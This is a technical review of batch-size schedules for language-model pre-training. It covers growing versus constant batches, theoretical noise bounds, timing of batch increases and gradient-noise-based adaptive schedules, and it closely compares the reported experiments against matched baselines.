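A slow average can't explain the results of Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, because their $\beta_2$ of 0.95 averages over only about 20 steps. After 10 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, they either divided the rate by 16, multiplied the batch by 16, or divided the rate by 4 and multiplied the batch by 4. All three gave nearly the same loss curve, while dividing the rate by 4 alone gave a different one. Under Seesaw's rule, multiplying the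 batch by 16 should have matched dividing the rate by 4. Their batch grew to 7.8 million tokens, and at that size noise may no longer dominate the gradient. If so, $\sqrt{v}$ would stop shrinking as the batch grows, which might explain the mismatch. But Meterez's team tried the one-for-one exchange at such large batches, and it did worse than Seesaw. The conflict is unresolved. Li and colleagues also found that runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size at every step can still end with different losses.

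### Against a matched constant batch

*Seesaw* compared its growing batch schedule with baselines that kept the starting batch size throughout, and found that a growing batch can reach about the same loss in roughly a third fewer steps. Meterez's team did not train a constant-batch baseline with the same number of steps as the growing schedule, so the results don't show that growing the batch reaches a lower loss than such a baseline would.

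Their table allows a rough estimate of how Seesaw compares with a constant batch that takes the same number of steps. Seesaw takes $2/\pi$ as many steps on the same data as a run that stays at the starting batch size, so its average batch is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times the starting one. For a Seesaw run that starts at 256 sequences, the matching constant batch is therefore about 400, which lies between two sizes that the team trained. If loss rises linearly with the logarithm of batch size between those two sizes, the constant-batch run would reach about 3.058 for the smallest model, 2.866 for the middle one and 2.696 for the largest. Seesaw's losses are lower by 0.023, 0.010 and 0.008.

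That suggests a small benefit from growing the batch, but the estimate is probably biased towards Seesaw. Loss tends to rise faster at larger batches, so the true value at 400 should lie below the straight line. The four learning rates were also about a factor of three apart, so some of the constant runs may have been far from their best setting.

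## When should the batch grow if its average size is fixed?

Seesaw's estimated advantage over a matched constant batch was small, but it suggests that timing may matter even when the data and the number of steps are the same. Noise in an early gradient harms the final loss less than noise in a late one, because later steps erase much of it. A schedule should therefore use smaller batches early and larger ones late. How late the batch should grow depends mainly on the learning rate, and the main papers on the question disagree.

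### Noise that later steps erase

Li and colleagues fix the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps $T$ and the total data $D$, then ask how to divide the data among the steps. They start from an upper bound on the final loss of SGD when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$, and let $R_t$ be the learning rate still to be spent, which is the sum of the rates over all later steps. The bound is

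$$L_T \approx L_* + \frac{d^2}{2R_0} + \frac{G^2}{2}\sum_t \frac{\eta_t^2}{R_t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_t \frac{1}{B_t}\cdot\frac{\eta_t^2}{R_t}$$

Here $L_*$ is the lowest possible loss, $d$ the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, $G$ the largest size of the true gradient and $\sigma^2$ the largest per-example variance. The second term is the loss added by not travelling far enough, and the third is the loss added by long steps even when the gradients are exact. Only the last term contains the batch size.

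Each step adds noise of variance $\eta_t^2\sigma^2/B_t$, and dividing by $R_t$ accounts for how much of that noise the remaining steps can remove. Suppose a run has two steps and the noise of the second counts four times as much as the noise of the first. With three examples in each step, the noise term is proportional to $1/3 + 4/3 = 1.67$. With two examples in the first step and four in the second, it is $1/2 + 4/4 = 1.5$. No other split of six examples does better. The batch should grow with the square root of the weight on its noise, which gives

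$$B_t \propto \frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt{R_t}}$$

with a constant that makes the batches add up to $D$. The peak learning rate drops out, since doubling every rate multiplies all the batches by the same factor and the data limit scales them back. So do the size of the model and the variance of its gradients.

The same method works if training time is limited instead of the average batch size. If a step's duration grew only as the square root of its batch size, the best batch would be proportional to $(\eta_t/\sqrt{R_t})^{4/3}$, a steeper ramp.

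This argument for growth differs from the one based on the critical batch size. McCandlish's team found that the gradient noise scale rises during training, whereas Li's formula treats $\sigma^2$ and $G$ as constants. In the formula, growing the batch helps only because early noise has more time to fade than later noise.

The bound is not proven for neural networks, because their loss is not convex. Li and colleagues use it as an approximation, fitting $L_*$, $d^2$, $G^2$ and $\sigma^2$ to the loss curve of a 1-billion-weight model. The fit was close after the first part of training, both in runs that varied the learning rate and in those that varied the batch. Four free constants can fit many smooth curves, though, so the comparisons between schedules are the more important test.

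### Schedules for four learning rates

The table gives the best batch as a multiple of its average, for four ways of setting the learning rate.

| Share of steps completed | Linear decay to zero | Cosine decay to zero | Constant, then linear decay over the last 10% | Constant throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
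| 75% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.29 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 5.00 |

With a linear decay, $R_t$ falls as the square of the learning rate, so $\eta_t/\sqrt{R_t}$ is constant and a constant batch is best. A cosine decay flattens out near zero, so the last steps are too short to need accurate gradients. The best batch size then starts at its average, rises by about 20%, returns to the average after 70% of the steps and shrinks towards zero.

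That last part of the advice depends on how far the learning rate decays. Many cosine schedules stop at a tenth of the peak learning rate. With that floor, the formula keeps the batch within about 25% of its average size for 95% of the steps, then raises it to twice the average with 1% of the steps left.

The third schedule, a constant rate followed by a short linear decay, calls for real growth. Let $c$ be the share of steps at the constant rate, here 0.9. The batch starts at $1/(1+c) = 0.53$ times its average and reaches $1/\sqrt{1-c^2} = 2.29$ times when the decay begins, where it stays. In units of $\eta\sigma^2/\bar{B}$, with $\eta$ the peak rate and $\bar{B}$ the average batch, the noise term for a constant batch is

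$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19 = 2.47$$

and for the best schedule it is $1 + c = 1.90$. That is a cut of 23%, equivalent to the noise reduction from a constant batch 30% larger. For a cosine, the noise term falls only from 1.061 to 1. For a constant learning rate over 40,000 steps, it falls from about 5.3 to 2.

The first half of the steps contributes only 15% of the 2.47, and the last tenth contributes 40%. A single well-timed doubling can therefore capture most of the benefit. The next table gives the results of the same formula for schedules that double the batch once and use the same number of steps and the same amount of data as the constant batch.

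| Share of data before the doubling | Batch before and after, relative to the average | Noise term | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55, 1.10 | 2.34 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.75, 1.50 | 2.05 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.80, 1.60 | 2.03 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.85, 1.70 | 2.05 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.95, 1.90 | 2.33 | 6% |

Anywhere between half and 70% of the data is about equally good, and a very early or very late doubling is worth little.

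The bound also weakens the case for growing the batch at all. With the best batch schedule, the noise term equals $2\sigma^2 R_0/(\bar{B}T)$ for any learning-rate schedule. A linear decay with a constant batch reaches the same value and has the smallest possible third term. Under this theory, no combination of learning-rate and batch schedules beats a constant batch with a linear decay at a well-chosen peak rate, and growing the batch only makes up for a learning rate that stays high too long.

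Real networks do not follow the theory that closely. In one set of constant-batch runs by Li and colleagues, holding the learning rate constant for a long stretch and then decaying it quickly gave a best loss of 2.995, against 3.035 with a linear decay. Those decays stopped at a tenth of the peak rate, and the team tried only three peak rates. If the long constant stretch is better for reasons the bound does not cover, growing the batch on top of it could still help.

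### Runs at equal steps and equal data

Li and colleagues ran some of the few comparisons with a matched constant batch. They pre-trained on a public collection of educational web text using Muon-NSGD, a variant of Muon. For a Llama-style model with 1 billion weights, growing the batch lowered the best perplexity by 0.8% with a cosine learning-rate schedule, 2.5% with a constant learning rate and final decay, and 14.6% with a constant learning rate throughout. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these gains correspond to about 0.008, 0.025 and 0.16 in loss. The gains follow the same order as the predicted reductions in noise.

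The largest gain, 14.6%, is over the least useful baseline, since few people would finish a run without lowering the learning rate. Much of that gain probably reflects noise that an ordinary decay would have removed. The 2.5% gain is more relevant because its baseline had already decayed the learning rate to zero.

Across models of different sizes, the growing batch reached the same loss with 15% better compute efficiency for the Llama family and 6% for a mixture-of-experts family modelled on Qwen3. Both families used a constant rate with a 10% decay. The difference may be partly due to batch size, since the theory predicts that the gain should shrink in proportion as the average batch grows. The Llama runs averaged about 262,000 tokens per batch and the Qwen3 runs 2.1 million. The gain was still useful in the 1-billion-weight model when the batch was increased eightfold, from 128,000 tokens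 to about 1 million, but some production runs use tens of millions.

They also compared final models on eight question-answering and language benchmarks, at a fixed budget of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. With the growing batch, the Llama model, which has about 6.6 billion weights, scored higher on all eight, by 1.1 points on average, and the Qwen3 model scored higher on seven, by 1.3 points on average. The Llama model saw only about 2.5 billion tokens within that budget, less than half a token per weight, so its scores are weak evidence of how a fully trained model of that size would perform.

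Li's team used AdamW to check the loss formula and to fine-tune a 0.6-billion-weight model on mathematics problems for 500 steps, where the growing batch also did better overall. The pre-training gains all come from Muon-NSGD. These gains held when the team stored the weights in 32 bits but vanished when it used 16-bit numbers throughout.

### Growing the batch against lowering the rate

One of the team's experiments compared schedules under AdamW pre-training, and the growing batch did worse every time. The team trained a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model for 10,000 steps on 2.6 billion tokens. One run kept the batch at 256 sequences and lowered the learning rate tenfold. The other kept the learning rate constant and raised the batch size tenfold, so the two runs had the same ratio of learning rate to batch size at every step. With the linear schedule, the batch grew from about 100 sequences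 to about 1,000. Both runs used the same data, number of steps and average batch size.

Across three shapes of schedule and three peak rates, lowering the learning rate gave a lower validation loss in all nine comparisons, by 0.017 to 0.743. These are the results at the best of the three rates for each method:

| Shape of the schedule | Constant batch, falling rate | Constant rate, growing batch | Difference |
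|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, then decay | 2.995 | 3.033 | 0.038 |
| Cosine | 3.042 | 3.082 | 0.040 |
| Linear | 3.035 | 3.059 | 0.024 |

The 0.743 comes from the lowest peak learning rate, 0.0003, and mostly reflects a rate that was too low. To use the same total data, the growing-batch run has to hold its rate at the harmonic mean of the falling rate, which is about 39% of the peak for the linear schedule and 32% for the cosine. The falling rate averages 55% of the peak in both cases, so the growing-batch runs had a lower average rate, and a low peak makes that shortfall worse. The growing-batch runs all did best at the highest peak rate tested, 0.003, so a higher one might have narrowed the remaining 0.02–0.04 gap.

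The experiment also replaced learning-rate decay with batch growth one for one, contrary to the square-root rule for Adam behind Seesaw. It is good evidence that growing the batch is a poor full replacement for learning-rate decay under AdamW, but it doesn't test Li's schedule, which keeps the decay and redistributes the data around it.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks

Wang and colleagues let the number of steps vary. They fix the total data and keep the learning rate constant, so a smaller batch buys more steps. They study SGD on a linear model with infinitely many features, some much stronger than others. After training time $t$, which is the number of steps times the learning rate, the loss above its minimum is roughly

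$$t^{-s} + \eta\sigma^2\int_0^t \frac{(t-\tau+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

where $b(\tau)$ is the batch size at time $\tau$. The first term is what remains to be learned. The exponent $s$ measures how easy the task is, and a small $s$ means that much of the target lies in weak features, which take a long time to learn. The second term adds up past noise, discounted by its age. The number $\beta$, which is greater than 1, says how quickly the features weaken, and a larger $\beta$ makes the model forget noise faster.

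For an easy task, one with $s > 1 - 1/\beta$, the best batch grows throughout the run in proportion to

$$(T-t+1)^{\frac{1}{2\beta}-1}$$

where $T$ is the total training time. As $\beta$ approaches 1 the exponent approaches $-1/2$, which is the schedule that Li's formula gives for a constant learning rate. With $\beta = 2$ the exponent is $-3/4$ and growth is more concentrated at the end. The last tenth of the steps would use 56% of the data, compared with 32% under Li's formula.

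For a hard task, the best schedule keeps the batch at its minimum size for most of the run and grows it only near the end. Extending the small-batch phase adds steps, which a hard task needs, but leaves less time for the noise from that phase to decay. The best time to switch balances these two effects, and the share of the data left for the large batch shrinks as the total data grows.

With $\beta = 2$ and $s = 0.4$, a hard case the team simulated, ten times as much data reduces that share by only about 14%, so "late" may mean well before the last few per cent of any run of practical length.

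If the schedule can use only two fixed batch sizes, in theory it is best to use the larger one throughout for an easy task. Whether a language model should start small therefore depends on whether language is an easy or a hard task. Wang and colleagues treat it as a hard task because late switches worked best in their experiments, but they did not estimate $s$ or $\beta$ for a language model.

### Fast catch-up

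Wang and colleagues use the name fast catch-up for the effect that Vyas's team saw in GPT-2 small, in which the loss after a switch to a larger batch soon joins the large-batch curve. Their formula also predicts how quickly this happens. At the same step, two constant-batch runs differ in loss only by the noise, about

$$\eta\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{B_1} - \frac{1}{B_2}\right)$$

After the switch, this difference shrinks as $\delta^{-(1-1/\beta)}$, where $\delta$ is the elapsed time. With $\beta = 2$, it falls to about a tenth after 100 units of time. On a hard task the large-batch loss barely changes over that time, so the two curves seem to merge.

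Wang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion weights, about 209 million of them active for each token, on roughly 0.4 trillion tokens. They started with a batch of 640 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Runs that switched to a larger batch after 9,500 and 38,000 steps both caught up with a run that used the larger batch throughout. If the larger batch was 1,280 sequences, as in one of their comparisons at equal data, the run that switched later had used about 430 billion tokens by step 60,000, compared with about 630 billion for the constant large batch. In another run, the batch rose in stages from 640 to 1,280, 1,920 and 2,560, and after each increase the loss joined the curve for a constant batch of the new size.

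Catch-up compares runs after the same number of steps. For the comparison at equal data, the step counts and average batches are:

| Batch of 640 sequences until | Steps on 0.4 trillion tokens | Average batch |
|---|---|---|
| the start (1,280 throughout) | 38,100 | 1,280 |
| 50 billion tokens | 42,900 | 1,138 |
| 200 billion tokens | 57,200 | 853 |
| 300 billion tokens | 66,800 | 731 |
| the end (640 throughout) | 76,300 | 640 |

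Wang's team found that switching to a larger batch later in training gave lower losses than switching earlier or keeping the batch constant. Later switches allow more steps, which may explain their lead over early switches but not over a constant batch of 640, which had 14% more steps than the latest switch. The team did not train the matched constant batch of 731, but it would probably not have done much better, since it is so close to 640. So at a constant learning rate, growing the batch near the end seems to help.

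A finer search trained a 200-million-weight model on 4 billion tokens and tested 17 points for switching from 256 to 512 sequences, including the start and end of training. Across repeated runs, the best switch came after about 70% of the data. That schedule takes about 51,000 steps and has an average batch of 301, while a constant batch takes 60,000 steps at 256 sequences and 30,000 at 512. In a 50-million-weight model, the data remaining after the best switch followed a power law in the total data, as the theory predicts. But the largest data budget was less than four times the smallest, a short range for fitting a power law.

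In all these runs the learning rate stayed constant after warm-up. The team compared growing the batch with lowering the learning rate, using a 50-million-weight model trained on 1 billion tokens. Doubling the batch after 70%, 80% and 90% of the data took about 21% fewer steps than keeping it at its starting size. The final loss was about the same as with a cosine or late linear decay of the learning rate, which suggests that this schedule saves steps but doesn't lower the loss.

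Later switches also did better in repeat experiments with a cosine schedule, on models of 50 million and 0.5 billion weights. The curves still merged, but more slowly near the end, where the short steps take longer to erase old noise.

### The fourfold saving

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, the study by Zhou and colleagues that found equal loss curves at equal ratios of rate to batch, reaches the same advice by a different argument. It treats late training as a choice between valleys of the loss. If $\tau$ is the noise temperature, proportional to $\eta/B$, a long run tends to settle in the valley with the lowest value of

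$$F = L_{\min} + \frac{\tau}{2}\ln\det H$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the loss at the bottom and $H$ the Hessian there. With a single weight, compare a narrow valley with curvature 100 and a bottom at 0 with a wide one with curvature 1 and a bottom at 0.1. The first has $F = 2.3\tau$ and the second $F = 0.1$, so the run prefers the deeper, narrower valley once $\tau$ is below about 0.043. Raising the batch late lowers $\tau$ when the depth of the valley has become the thing that matters.

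The formula describes a process that has reached equilibrium with infinitely small steps, and a real run may meet neither condition. Zhou's team say the formula does not fully explain why loss curves merge after a change of batch size.

Most of their evidence comes from models with 93 million and 170 million weights, trained at a constant learning rate. All runs started at 0.49 million tokens per batch and moved to two or four times that size at different points. Their losses again ended on the same curve when plotted against steps. Under a fixed token budget, later increases gave lower losses. They therefore advise growing the batch when the loss has nearly stopped falling.

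Their most striking result is that a run ramped up to 7.8 million tokens per batch matched a run with a constant batch of 7.8 million while using about a quarter of the tokens. They do not give the number of steps for either run, but in their other runs the loss depends on the step count once the batch sizes are equal, so the two probably took about the same number of steps. Ramping would then save data and computation but not steps.

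Using a quarter of the data over the same number of steps also makes the average batch a quarter as large, or about 1.9 million tokens. The constant batch of 7.8 million is the ramp's maximum, so it is the large constant run of a four-run comparison, not the matched one. The study may include a matched run elsewhere. The team trained constant batches of several sizes for 20,480 steps each, and the run at 1.9 million tokens used about 40 billion tokens, exactly a quarter of what the run at 7.8 million used. It finished with a higher loss than the larger run. If the ramp also ran for 20,480 steps, it beat its matched constant batch. As in Wang's experiments, though, neither run lowered its learning rate, and doing so might have given the same gain.

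### Early warm-up and late growth

Advice on timing depends on what each team held fixed:

| Source | Held fixed | Learning rate | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Data and steps | Any schedule that decays to zero | Follow the rate divided by the square root of the rate left to spend |
| Wang and colleagues | Data | Constant | On hard tasks, stay small and switch late, at about 70% of the data in one test |
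| Zhou and colleagues, on the loss landscape | Data or steps | Constant | Grow once the loss has nearly stopped falling |
| Zhou and colleagues, on setting the batch size | Data | Constant | Grow steadily from early on |

The last of these, from *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, builds a schedule from the optimal batch size, which rises as the final loss falls. But each optimum is the best constant batch size for a whole run that ends at a given loss. Using it at the point where a longer run reaches that loss adds an assumption, because a constant batch size has to suit the early steps as well as the last ones.

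A batch warm-up at the start of training has little in common with any of these schedules. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the batch for the language model GLM-130B grew from about 0.4 million to 8.7 million tokens over the first 2.5% of the data. The average batch was therefore about 95% of the final size, so most of the noise that matters at the end came from steps at full size. Under Li's formula, such a ramp does almost nothing to lower the final loss. It may still keep training stable while the learning rate rises, which the formula does not model.

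The landscape study presents its advice as the opposite of Merrill's early batch warm-up, but Merrill's second doubling of the batch size came after 83% of the pre-training data. The batch size in that run started at 0.57 times its average and ended at 2.28 times, close to the 0.53 and 2.29 that Li's formula gives for a constant learning rate with a short final decay.

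## Can gradient noise measured during training set the batch size?

An adaptive schedule measures the gradient noise during training and enlarges the batch when the noise becomes too large relative to the gradient, whereas the schedules compared so far fix their batch sizes in advance. In the best-controlled language-model runs, adaptive schedules that started with small batches came close to the loss of small-batch training in about a third as many steps. There is much less evidence that they beat a constant batch of the same average size, and the largest reported gains come from runs with poor settings.

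### The norm test

Most adaptive schedules use the norm test, which Richard Byrd and colleagues proposed in 2012. Let $G$ be the true gradient over all the data and $g$ the estimate from one batch. Suppose the error in $g$ is smaller than $G$ by at least some factor $\theta$, the threshold:

$$\lVert g - G \rVert \le \theta \lVert G \rVert, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

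$$2\, g \cdot G \ge \lVert g \rVert^2 + (1 - \theta^2)\lVert G \rVert^2$$

The right side is positive, so $g$ and $G$ point less than 90 degrees apart, and a short enough step against $g$ lowers the loss.

Computing $G$ would take a pass over all the data, so the training program checks an average version of the condition. The expected squared error of $g$ is $\sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma^2$ is the per-example variance summed over all the weights. Each check has five steps:

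1. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch, and average them to get $g$.
2. Estimate $\sigma^2$ from the differences between the examples' gradients.
3. Compare $\sigma^2/B$ with $\theta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$.
4. If $\sigma^2/B$ is larger, set the next batch size to $\sigma^2/(\theta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2)$, where the two sides would be equal. Otherwise keep the current size.
5. Update the weights with $g$ as usual.

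A batch passes the test with threshold $\theta$ if it is at least $1/\theta^2$ times the gradient noise scale $N = \sigma^2/\lVert G \rVert^2$. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the batch at 4 times the noise scale or more, and a threshold of 0.05 keeps it at 400 times or more. If the critical batch size equals the noise scale, McCandlish's curve implies that a run at 400 times the noise scale needs about 400 times the minimum data. But Merrill's team found that the noise scale of language models was several orders of magnitude smaller than the batch size they could use, so a small threshold may waste less data than this calculation suggests.

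Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 100 and $\lVert G \rVert^2$ is 1, so the noise scale $N$ is 100 examples. With a threshold $\theta$ of 0.5, a batch of 64 fails the test because its expected squared error is 1.56 and the limit is 0.25. Passing would take 400 examples. But the program uses $\lVert g \rVert^2$, which includes the noise and averages $1 + 1.56 = 2.56$, so it raises the batch size only to 156. Further checks raise it to 244 and then 284, and the batch size levels off at about 300. In general, it levels off at $N(1-\theta^2)/\theta^2$.

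The same substitution limits how fast the batch can grow. If noise dominates, $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is about $\sigma^2/B$, and the next batch size is about $B/\theta^2$. With a threshold of $\theta = 0.2$, one failed check can raise the batch size from 256 to 6,400.

The norm test counts noise in every direction, including noise perpendicular to the gradient, which does not change how fast the loss falls to first order. The less strict inner product test counts only noise along the gradient and usually increases the batch size more slowly.

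Lau, Liu and Kolar (2026), in *ADADAGRAD*, prove a guarantee for AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam that divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. If every batch passes an exact version of the test, their bound on the smallest squared gradient seen in $K$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, compared with the usual $1/\sqrt{K}$ for constant batches.

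The faster rate is measured in steps and does not account for how many examples each step uses. If the squared gradient falls as $1/k$, the test requires a batch that grows in proportion to $k$, so $K$ steps use about $K^2$ examples. Reaching a squared gradient of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps and $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. A constant batch needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which also use about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The theory therefore supports a saving in steps but not in examples. For AdaGrad, the proof also needs a separate test for every weight, which the team left out of its experiments because of the computation required.

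### Reading the noise from parallel workers

Estimating $\sigma^2$ directly requires each example's gradient, but ordinary training software only produces the average over a batch. Storing the separate gradients for a model with a billion weights would take a billion numbers per example.

Lau, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Adaptive Batch Size Strategies for Distributed Local Gradient Methods*, get the variance from gradients that parallel training computes anyway. If $J$ GPUs share a batch of $B$ examples, GPU number $j$ computes an average gradient $g_j$ over $B/J$ of them. The variance of $g_j$ is $\sigma^2$ divided by $B/J$, so multiplying the spread between GPUs by $B/J$ recovers $\sigma^2$:

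$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{B}{J} \cdot \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert g_j - g \rVert^2$$

With a batch of 256 on four GPUs, each GPU averages the gradients of 64 examples. If the variance of a single example's gradient, $\sigma^2$, is 100, the GPU averages have a variance of about 1.56, and multiplying by 64 gives 100 again. The GPUs have to exchange a little more data for this, but they don't have to store a separate gradient for each example. Four GPUs give a very rough estimate for any single weight, though the sum over millions of weights should be steadier.

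The formula printed in the language-model paper by Lau and colleagues lacks the factor $B/J$, which is probably an error in the text, not the code. Without that factor, the test could hardly raise the batch above $3/\theta^2$ on four GPUs, which is 75 sequences at a threshold of 0.2, yet their batches reached 8,192.

### Image classifiers

*ADADAGRAD* trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with Adam. With a constant batch size, validation accuracy was 91.5% at 4,096 images, 89.5% at 8,192, 86.3% at 16,384, 74.6% at 32,768 and 57.5% at 50,000. The next table compares the adaptive runs with the estimated accuracy of a constant batch of the same average size, interpolated linearly in the logarithm of the batch size between these measurements.

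| Threshold | Steps | Average batch | Accuracy, adaptive (%) | Accuracy, matched constant batch, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1,126 | 8,880 | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| 0.075 | 900 | 11,108 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| 0.050 | 426 | 23,463 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| 0.025 | 211 | 47,380 | 62.3 | 59.7 |

The adaptive runs are ahead by one to three points. The estimate slightly overstates their lead, because accuracy falls faster at larger batches and the true constant-batch values should lie above a straight line. But two of the adaptive runs beat the measured constant batch of 8,192 while taking fewer steps, and that comparison doesn't depend on the estimate. With AdaGrad, the same kind of estimate puts the adaptive runs about a point behind at average batches of 5,892 and 7,123 images, but three points ahead at 20,615 and one point ahead at 44,934.

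The same paper has one of the few comparisons in which an adaptive run and a constant-batch run are closely matched in average batch size and number of steps. The team trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with AdaGrad for 100 epochs. At a threshold of 0.25, the adaptive batch averaged 30,152 images over 198 steps, while a constant batch of 30,000 took 199 steps. Both runs reached 97% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.1, the adaptive run and a constant batch of 40,000 both took 149 steps and reached 96%. The adaptive runs had slightly higher training losses than the constant ones, 0.13 against 0.10 at the first threshold and 0.15 against 0.13 at the second. Growing the batch brought no benefit here, though MNIST is so easy that it leaves little room for a difference.

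Lau and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in local SGD, where each GPU takes several steps on its own copy of the weights before the GPUs average their copies. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs on four GPUs. When the GPUs synchronised at every step, constant batches of 4,096 and 8,192 images per GPU reached 89.4% and 76.6% accuracy. Three adaptive runs averaged 4,868, 5,906 and 6,043 images per GPU and reached 84.6%, 83.2% and 82.1%. Constant batches of the same average sizes would reach an estimated 86.2%, 82.6% and 82.2%, so the adaptive schedule had no clear advantage.

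Adapting the batch size looked much better when the GPUs synchronised only every 16 steps. A constant batch of 8,192 then reached 48.2% accuracy, while an adaptive run with a larger average batch, 8,906, reached 76.5%. But the constant runs were close to failing altogether. With 32 steps between synchronisations, a constant batch of 12,500 per GPU scored 10.2%, about what random guessing gives with ten classes. The team had raised the learning rates of the constant runs in proportion to their batch size, which may have made the rates too high. The adaptive runs began with small batches and so avoided a difficult start.

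### Gradient diversity

Chen, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *DIVEBATCH*, set the batch size from a quantity called gradient diversity. For $n$ training examples with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}{\lVert \sum_i g_i \rVert^2}$$

$\Delta$ is $1/n$ if all the gradients are identical, and 1 if they are perpendicular and equally long. After each epoch, the batch size becomes $\delta n \Delta$, up to a maximum, where $\delta$ is a constant to tune. The learning rate changes in proportion to the batch size and also drops by a quarter every 20 epochs.

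This turns out to be the noise scale in another form. Dividing the top and bottom of $n\Delta$ by $n^2$ leaves the average squared gradient over the squared average gradient:

$$n\Delta = \frac{\lVert G \rVert^2 + \sigma^2}{\lVert G \rVert^2} = 1 + N$$

So the method sets the batch to about $\delta$ times the noise scale, which corresponds to a norm-test threshold of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 3.2, far looser than the norm test permits. Unlike the norm test, the method lets the batch shrink again and measures the gradients over a whole epoch while the weights are changing.

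Chen's team first tried it on 20,000 artificial data points. For logistic regression (a model with a single layer of weights), the best values of $\delta$ were so large that the batch jumped to its maximum of 4,096 after a few epochs. Validation loss levelled off sooner than with constant batches of 128 or 4,096, but at a higher value, and accuracy was about the same. For a two-layer network, the batch could grow to about 5,000 without much harm, while a constant batch of 4,096 did far worse than one of 512.

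On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, DIVEBATCH came within 1% of its final performance 1.06 to 5.0 times as fast as constant small-batch SGD and AdaBatch, but with a slight loss in performance. AdaBatch raises the batch size and lowers the learning rate at epochs fixed in advance. This measure of speed can overstate the advantage of a method with lower final performance, because the method has a lower target to reach. The comparison also lacked a constant batch of the same average size, so it doesn't show whether the speed-up came from the measurement or from the larger batch.

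### Llama-type models from 300 million to 3 billion weights

Lau and colleagues make the strongest claims for adaptive schedules in language-model training, reporting that their norm-test schedules outperform both constant batches and batch ramps. They trained with AdamW on 2 million sequences from C4, each 2,048 tokens long for the two smaller models and 512 for the largest. The table pairs each adaptive run with the constant batch size nearest to that run's average.

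| Weights | Threshold | Steps | Average batch | Validation loss | Nearest constant batch | Its steps | Its validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.15 | 531 | 3,770 | 3.811 | 4,096 | 489 | 5.741 |
| 300 million | 0.2 | 254 | 7,878 | 4.720 | 8,192 | 245 | 6.192 |
| 300 million | 0.25 | 843 | 2,373 | 3.361 | 2,048 | 977 | 5.005 |
| 300 million | 0.275 | 252 | 7,965 | 4.677 | 8,192 | 245 | 6.192 |
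| 1.1 billion | 0.05 | 261 | 7,676 | 5.671 | 8,192 | 245 | 4.893 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.085 | 274 | 7,312 | 4.256 | 8,192 | 245 | 4.893 |
| 3 billion | 0.05 | 249 | 8,045 | 4.935 | 8,192 | 245 | 5.104 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 253 | 7,926 | 5.031 | 8,192 | 245 | 5.104 |
| 3 billion | 0.15 | 259 | 7,726 | 4.554 | 8,192 | 245 | 5.104 |

At a threshold of 0.15, the smallest model's final loss was 1.93 lower than in its nearly matched constant-batch run, so it gave the correct next token about seven times as much probability on average. That is a very large gain, given that even a sixteenfold increase in batch size raised Adam's loss by only 0.163 in Dang's tuned runs.

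The constant runs of the smallest model seem to have gone wrong. With a batch of 4,096, it ended at 5.741, while the 1.1-billion-weight model ended at 3.817 on the same data in the same number of steps. A larger model should do somewhat better, but not by as much as 1.9.

The run with a threshold of 0.275 hints at the cause. Its final loss was 1.5 lower than that of the constant batch of 8,192, though it took only seven more steps. If its batch size jumped straight from 256 to the maximum, it took only about seven small-batch steps, covering roughly 0.1% of the data, before continuing as a constant large-batch run. Those steps can't make much progress by themselves, but they give Adam's running averages time to settle while the learning rate is still very low. The constant-batch run had only two or three warm-up steps, and a longer warm-up might have given it the same benefit.

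Every run also took too few steps. By the formula of Zhang's team, a run on 4.1 billion tokens can use a batch of up to about 750,000 tokens, or 370 sequences of this length. Even the smallest constant batch, 2,048 sequences, is more than five times that limit, and the maximum batch of 8,192 is about 22 times it.

Training and validation losses were nearly equal in these runs, although Lau and colleagues present their method as a way to narrow the generalisation gap. The adaptive run that reached a validation loss of 3.811 had a training loss of 3.764, and the constant run that reached 5.741 had a training loss of 5.722. The runs passed over the data only once, so the schedules reduced the gap in loss between runs on equal amounts of data rather than the generalisation gap.

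A higher threshold tolerates more noise and should give smaller batches. That held in the two larger models but not in the smallest, where the average batch size fluctuated as the threshold rose. The losses were erratic even in the 1.1-billion-weight model, where raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.085 added only four steps and lowered the loss by 0.86. The noise test ran at every step without averaging over time, and the batch never shrank, so a single unusual measurement could enlarge it for the rest of the run.

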